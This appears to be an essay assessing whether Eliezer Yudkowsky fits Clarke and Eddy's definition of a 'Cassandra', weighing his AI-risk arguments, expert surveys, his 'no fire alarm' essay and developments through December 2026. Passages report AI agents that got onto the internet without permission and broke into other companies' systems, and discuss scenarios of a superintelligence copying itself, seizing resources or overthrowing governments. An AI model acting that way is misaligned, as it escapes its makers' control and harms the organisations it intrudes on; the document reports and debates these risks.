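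### Why start before anyone knows the date

Clarke and Eddy write in GeekWire that once an AI can broadly reprogram itself, it will be too late to add safeguards. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper gives a reason, using the example that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. Likewise, an AI with good goals should keep them when it rewrites its own code. The paper uses the example to show that good goals could last, but bad goals should last for the same reason. For example, an AI that wants paperclips would not choose a change that made it want fewer.

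Hanson responded that we know too little about future AI systems to do much useful work on controlling them now, so we should mostly wait. Yudkowsky admitted to Horgan that the tricks engineers learn on weaker AIs might carry over to superhuman ones, though he thought this unlikely. If they did, MIRI's work would have been unnecessary, and the money would have done more good buying mosquito nets.

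In the interview for *Warnings*, Yudkowsky refused to predict when superintelligence would arrive. The essay quotes him as saying that it "could be five years out; it could be forty years out", or sixty, and that nobody on the planet knows. Counting from 2017, that runs from about 2022 to 2077. He told Horgan that there was no graph of progress towards strong self-improvement, so nobody could know whether it was near or far. But he thought that waiting for certainty would leave no time to prepare. That is a sensible argument for starting early if the research might take decades. However, his forecast is hard to test, because several decades could pass without an intelligence explosion and without proving him wrong.

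Yudkowsky's forecast is also conditional. He said that the outcome would be bad by default if people built a self-improving AI without first working out how to give it safe goals, but that hard work could make it good. Clarke says much the same on Big Think. The GeekWire essay is more dramatic, reporting that Yudkowsky is "pretty sure he will fail" and thinks humanity is probably doomed. He could consistently believe both that a solution was possible, which is a claim about how AI works, and that people would not find it in time, which is a claim about how well they will deal with it.

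Many AI researchers thought the risk from advanced AI was important but not urgent. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked researchers about Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might pose a risk. About 70% said it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

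### Friendly AI and a treaty

Clarke and Eddy give more space to "Friendly AI" than to any other remedy. They say in GeekWire that AI "must be programmed with a set of ethical codes" that match humanity's. Yudkowsky and colleagues had argued against something close to this in 2010, warning that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down as a fixed list, and that an AI programmed with the moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested an AI that learns what people value by studying them, and that perhaps does what we would ask for if we knew more and had thought about it longer.

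McCluskey noticed a related mistake in the chapter, where the authors write that Yudkowsky envisions "a system of checks and balances" to make the growth of AI auditable and controllable. (The essay has nearly the same sentence.) He thought they had taken the idea from politics. He wrote that in Yudkowsky's scenario, it would work about as well as mice trying to control humans by setting up checks and balances among the humans.

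The word "auditable" has some basis in Yudkowsky's work. The 2010 paper says that inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not have shown that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but might have shown that it was searching for winning moves. People might likewise be able to verify what an AI is trying to do without predicting everything it will do. "Checks and balances" is much further from his views. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would not want to harm people, and he rejected the idea of adding a separate "conscience module" to restrain one that did. Hanson's view is much closer to the idea of institutions that restrain powerful agents regardless of their motives.

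Friendly AI was also a somewhat dated summary by 2017. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), based on a 2016 talk, describes a more modest first goal. Researchers would build AI for fairly concrete tasks, such as building a million houses, and use it to prevent global catastrophes. They would put off more ambitious systems, such as an AI that learns human values and acts on them, until the immediate danger had passed.

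On Big Think, Clarke gives another remedy, saying that Yudkowsky's fears lead him to want an international treaty limiting AI development, with monitoring to make sure that no AI exceeds the limits. Yudkowsky did come to support something like this years later, but his published views at the time were different. The 2010 paper says that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because AI offers large benefits and competitive advantages. In 2016, when Horgan asked Yudkowsky what he would do as king of the world, he said that no law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long. He would have preferred a "Manhattan Project on an island", where well-paid researchers could work on AI without publishing results that brought the danger closer.

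Yudkowsky may have told Clarke and Eddy something different in person. But their essay doesn't mention a treaty, and it says that no supranational organisation can track all efforts to build superintelligence. A monitored treaty sounds more like an idea from a national security official than from Yudkowsky in 2017.

### What AI researchers expected

McCluskey thought the book did a fairly good job of portraying Yudkowsky's concerns, with less embarrassing mistakes than a typical layman's summary. He also disputed its account of expert opinion. According to the chapter, almost all the computer scientists and neuroscientists who know the subject expect an intelligence explosion within seventy years, and most expect it by 2040. McCluskey replied that fewer than half of them predict an intelligence explosion at all. He suspected Clarke and Eddy had confused it with human-level AI, and thought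 they overstated the agreement even about that.

The 2040 date may come from Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They defined human-level AI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of existing by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The sample leaned towards people interested in the subject, since 115 replies came from participants in conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Only 29 came from the 100 most-cited AI researchers.

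Grace and colleagues surveyed a broader sample, 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They used a more demanding definition, under which machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They published in the same month as *Warnings*, so Clarke and Eddy could not have used their results.

| | Müller and Bostrom, all | Müller and Bostrom, most-cited | Grace and colleagues |
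|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds of human-level AI | 2040 | 2050 | About 2061 |
| Chance of AI far beyond human level within 2 years of that | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of this within 30 years | 75% | 50% | Not given |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome | 18% (mean) | 8% (mean) | 5% (median) |

Neither survey comes close to the near-unanimity the book describes. Someone who accepted the overall medians in the first survey would see only about a 5% chance (half of 10%) that human-level AI would arrive by 2040 and superintelligence would follow within two years. Grace and colleagues also asked whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Only 29% of respondents thought this likely or quite likely, while 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

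The answers changed with the wording of the question, though. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, the date for even odds moved from 45 years away to 122. Such figures give a rough idea of what researchers believed in 2016, but they are a poor guide to when anything would happen.

Clarke and Eddy did not need to exaggerate the consensus. If nearly every expert had expected an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky would not have been the outlier they were looking for, at least on that point. The bottom row of the table would have been better evidence for their case. Researchers who mostly rejected the explosion argument still put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at around 5%, which is high enough to justify the closer look they asked for.

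## Whether Yudkowsky fits the book's definition, in 2017 and now

Clarke and Eddy ask in their GeekWire essay, "Is Yudkowsky a modern-day Cassandra?" They leave the question open, so the ratings below are not theirs. Yudkowsky is hard to rate on the component that matters most to Clarke, the warner.

### Expertise and evidence

Yudkowsky lacks the usual marks of a recognised expert. He never finished high school, according to the online profile *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, and by 2017 he had not built any of the leading AI systems. But when he took up the problem of controlling machines smarter than people, no university taught it, and he did more than almost anyone to turn it into a field. Even Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), founders of the AI start-up Mechanize, who reject his conclusions, describe him as the "central figure" of the AI safety community.

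So he was an expert on the arguments about dangerous AI, but much less of an expert on the AI systems of the day. A medium rating seems fair for 2017. His credentials have hardly changed since, though they matter less now that some of the most eminent AI researchers share part of his concern.

Yudkowsky fits the book's definition less well on data. His argument started from a 1965 proposal by the mathematician I. J. Good that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. When he set out the danger at length in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), he had no data that could quantify it, whereas Markopolos had Madoff's reported returns and van Heerden could measure levees.

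A defender could call this demand for measurements scientific reticence. That is a fair reply, but it could be used to defend any warning about a machine that doesn't exist yet. Hansen at least has measurements of real ice to put into his simulations. Critics were still making the same complaint after 2017. Barnett and colleagues expected *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to be full of evidence, and were disappointed. Kraus (2025) reached the verdict in the title of his Lawfare review of the same book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Yudkowsky deserves a low rating on "data-driven" for 2017, and perhaps a medium one now that AI companies have begun to report real cases of their systems disobeying them.

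### Earlier predictions

Clarke says that Cassandras have typically never predicted a disaster before, but Yudkowsky had. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected some of his early forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) would arrive by 2010, and he thought somebody was virtually certain to misuse it. Two years later, he expected his own institute to produce an AI smarter than people, probably around 2008 or 2010.

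Both dates were badly wrong. The second forecast was more of a hope than a warning, since he wanted to build superintelligence himself. He deserves credit for later opposing a race he had once wanted to win. His early record is a good reason to distrust any date he gives, but it is weaker evidence about whether an AI would keep bad goals once it had them, because neither forecast tested that.

Yudkowsky had mostly stopped giving dates by the time Clarke and Eddy met him, but he did not become more cautious in predicting the outcome. Kraus recalls a post from April Fool's Day 2022, only ostensibly a joke, in which Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem (how to give an AI the goals its makers intend) "or even try very hard".

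### How the critics behaved

Clarke's last test is whether critics engage with the analysis or reject it out of hand. Some people laughed at Yudkowsky, but his best critic, Hanson, took him very seriously. Their collected debate runs to more than 370 pages, and in it Hanson objects to the analysis itself. Hanson also wanted to put off most of the work, which the book would call the "now is not the time" fallacy, but he gave a reason for waiting. The critics therefore add little to the case for Yudkowsky as a Cassandra, and a low rating on this test seems right.

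The other two components rate high, because the predicted disaster was unprecedented, enormous and outlandish, and no government office was responsible for preventing it. Yudkowsky also fits the softer parts of the warner's profile, since Clarke and Eddy call him "a divisive figure" and say that AI safety is his life's only work. He thus scores higher on factors that would help explain why people ignored him than on factors that bear on whether he is right.

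### Smoke without an alarm

In October 2017, five months after *Warnings* came out, Yudkowsky published his own explanation of why people don't react. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

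Everyone was trying to look calm while checking whether the others looked worried. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back more because they fear looking foolish than because they doubt there is a fire. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But everybody hears an alarm and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to walk out. He argued that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work), would come with no such signal.

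Clarke and Eddy's initial occurrence syndrome differs from the problem Yudkowsky describes because it affects what people believe. In his account, someone may already half believe the warning and still wait for others to act first. A better argument might overcome initial occurrence syndrome, but people who are waiting for others need a public signal. A National Warning Office might help them even if it discovered nothing new, because an official announcement would make it respectable to worry. Yudkowsky came closer to Clarke's view in his 2025 book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* cites the book's chapter on Chernobyl and the Titanic, where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people struggle to believe in an "unthinkable" disaster even after it has begun.

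The smoke experiment has the same weakness as much of the Coefficient, since people would also sit still if the smoke were harmless steam. In the essay, Yudkowsky argues that we should not expect to see AGI coming, because important inventions often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to experts. A reader in MetaFilter's 2017 discussion of the essay objected that AI had the opposite problem, because it had been said to be ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Both could be true, and together they suggest that experts' predicted dates deserve little weight.

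A LessWrong commenter used a 20-sided die to explain why it is hard to predict when a breakthrough will come. If you roll the die until you get a 1, you expect to need 20 rolls, and you still expect to need 20 more just before the 1 comes up. An expert could therefore forecast sensibly and still get no warning of a breakthrough that arrives at random. AI has been more predictable than that in at least one respect, because each generation of language models has been visibly better than the last.

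MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that people can "either act despite that, or not act". Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, was more relaxed. He expected "canaries" to collapse well before human-level AI, leaving ample time to react. In the forum thread *New article from Oren Etzioni*, one person replied that the time between the canaries and AGI might be short. Some canaries did appear in the summer of 2026, when AI companies admitted that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

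But the public alarm came in September, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Philip Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, finds the reaction odd, since Coxon was fairly junior and his claims were not new. It is much less odd if Yudkowsky is right about smoke. Once an insider had made the claims in public and other insiders had agreed, it was safer for everyone else to look worried. If so, Yudkowsky was partly wrong that there would be no fire alarm, because these statements by insiders worked rather like one.

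### Heard but not obeyed

A Cassandra's warning must also go unheeded, and in 2017 governments largely ignored Yudkowsky's. That began to change in 2023. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development. Yudkowsky went further in Time magazine, suggesting that countries should be willing to bomb data centres. A reporter also brought up AI safety at a White House briefing.

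That May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom Bensinger and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, call the three most cited living AI scientists. The heads of the main AI companies signed too. The statement made Yudkowsky's concern more respectable than it had ever been, but it called for no specific action, so chief executives could sign it and continue developing AI. Public attention then drifted to using AI for work and school.

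Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became an instant bestseller. In its fundraising appeal later that year, MIRI reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but that world leaders were still a long way from coordinating a response. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) note in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Congressman Brad Sherman held up the book in the chamber in January 2026. In October, KLCC listeners in Oregon heard in *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) that the world seemed "to be waking up".

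Yudkowsky is no longer ignored. Clarke allows for this, saying on Big Think that Cassandras sometimes see a problem first and others later come to agree. But most of the people who now share Yudkowsky's concern think only that AI might kill everyone, whereas he thinks it almost certainly will if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods.

He proposes a correspondingly drastic remedy, an international ban on building superintelligence, with governments monitoring the large collections of computer chips it would require. He would not accept a safer project instead. MIRI (2025) considered a single project under tight international controls, with all other development banned, and judged that by far the most likely result would still be that everyone dies.

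Governments are far from accepting Yudkowsky's view that nobody should build a superintelligence because nobody knows how to control one. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office set out plans for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and incident reporting.

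The bills before the US Congress come somewhat closer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in about July 2028. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, barring a slowdown.

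The companies have done a little on their own. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX urged a slowdown in September, and on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is more than another study, but far less than a stop. In the book's terms, Yudkowsky wants prevention and has mostly got proposals for surveillance and hedging. Officials can take his forecast seriously and still reject his remedy, as with Robert Ford's plan for Syria.

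### The 2017 claims in December 2026

Some of what Clarke and Eddy reported can now be checked.

| Claim in 2017 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will take over the work of improving AI | Partly happened |
| AI will act on the internet against its makers' wishes | Happened, without the feared takeover |
| AI will leap to superintelligence, perhaps overnight | Has not happened |
| Superintelligence will cause human extinction | Has not happened and cannot yet be judged |

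AI agents can now do programming tasks that take a person hours, and they help build their successors. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Jurkovic relays a calculation that the speed-up had arrived months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people thought absurdly fast when it came out in 2025. This evidence strongly supports the first part of Yudkowsky's argument, but it doesn't show that each improvement makes a bigger one possible, as an intelligence explosion requires.

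In 2017, Clarke and Eddy wrote that Yudkowsky feared a superintelligence would exploit the internet, copy itself to other servers and seize whatever it could reach. Yudkowsky and his co-authors report that, in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission and later broke into other companies' systems. Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026) reported that the AI companies themselves had made public statements about such incidents. None of these systems was a superintelligence, and none took over power grids or telephone networks. Still, the incidents would have seemed far-fetched in 2017, and they count against the idea that AI would simply do as it was told.

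Nothing like an overnight leap has occurred. Language models went from clumsy to very capable over several years, in public, which looks more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's. The leap might still come, and opinion on that has shifted a good deal since the 2016 surveys. In the podcast debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. Ege Erdil, one of the Mechanize founders who criticised Yudkowsky's book, gave about 20%. Paul Christiano, who years earlier had doubted a sudden explosion, said in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that without a slowdown there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

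Yudkowsky's prediction of extinction is harder to judge, because it applies only if someone builds superintelligence. We can infer little from people still being alive, since the danger does not yet exist. Soares has given a forecast with a time limit. He told Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, that the odds are better than even that humanity doesn't have ten years left. Anyone can score this forecast only if humanity survives. If people are still here in October 2036, his Brier score will be above 0.25, which is worse than he would have got by putting the odds at even.

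### The critics of 2026

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that it hardly matters whether the executives believe their own warnings, because talk of extinction helps them either way by drawing attention away from harms AI is already doing. She points out that they spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

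Ball argues that the AI industry has spent years teaching the public to see its engineers as geniuses whose work is beyond ordinary understanding, so journalists don't ask how they know when they say AI may kill everyone. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only say "Wow". Ball has found a real weakness in Clarke and Eddy's method. Someone can be very good at building AI without being good at predicting its effects on the world, and their Coefficient gives credit for expertise without separating the two skills.

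Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answers both of them in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He adds that the company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good answer to the charge of a marketing plot, which never fit Yudkowsky because he wants to shut down the industry's main project. It answers Lennard less well, because a sincere warning can still be a distraction.

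Neither Lennard's argument nor Ball's shows that the warning is false. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, goes further in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", including one in which an AI uses people's bodies to make paperclips. He mainly argues that intelligence is not a general power that can keep growing. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observing it and doing experiments, so an AI in a data centre, however clever, could not deduce everything it needed to defeat humanity.

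In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 across a very wide range of tasks, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of the human level. He also reviews Pinker's record. For example, Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple arithmetic. GPT-4 could do the arithmetic, and a later OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids.

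Alexander has the better argument about whether AI will keep improving. Pinker's point about experiments still holds, but it mostly concerns speed. If an AI has to test its ideas in the real world, an overnight takeover is less likely, and people have more chances to notice that something is wrong. They still might not be safe from an AI that was patient, or one that already ran many of the laboratories.

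Pinker returned to the subject at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Robbins (2026) reports in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that Pinker dismissed numerical estimates of doom as "moods with decimal points". Pinker is right that no agreed method produces these numbers, which run from more than 10% for some Anthropic researchers to above 50% for Soares. That is a reason to distrust the exact figures, including Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but not to treat the risk as zero. Robbins also observes that Pinker and Alexander agree more than they admit. Both think AI is dangerous and governments should regulate it, and neither wants the ban Yudkowsky is asking for.
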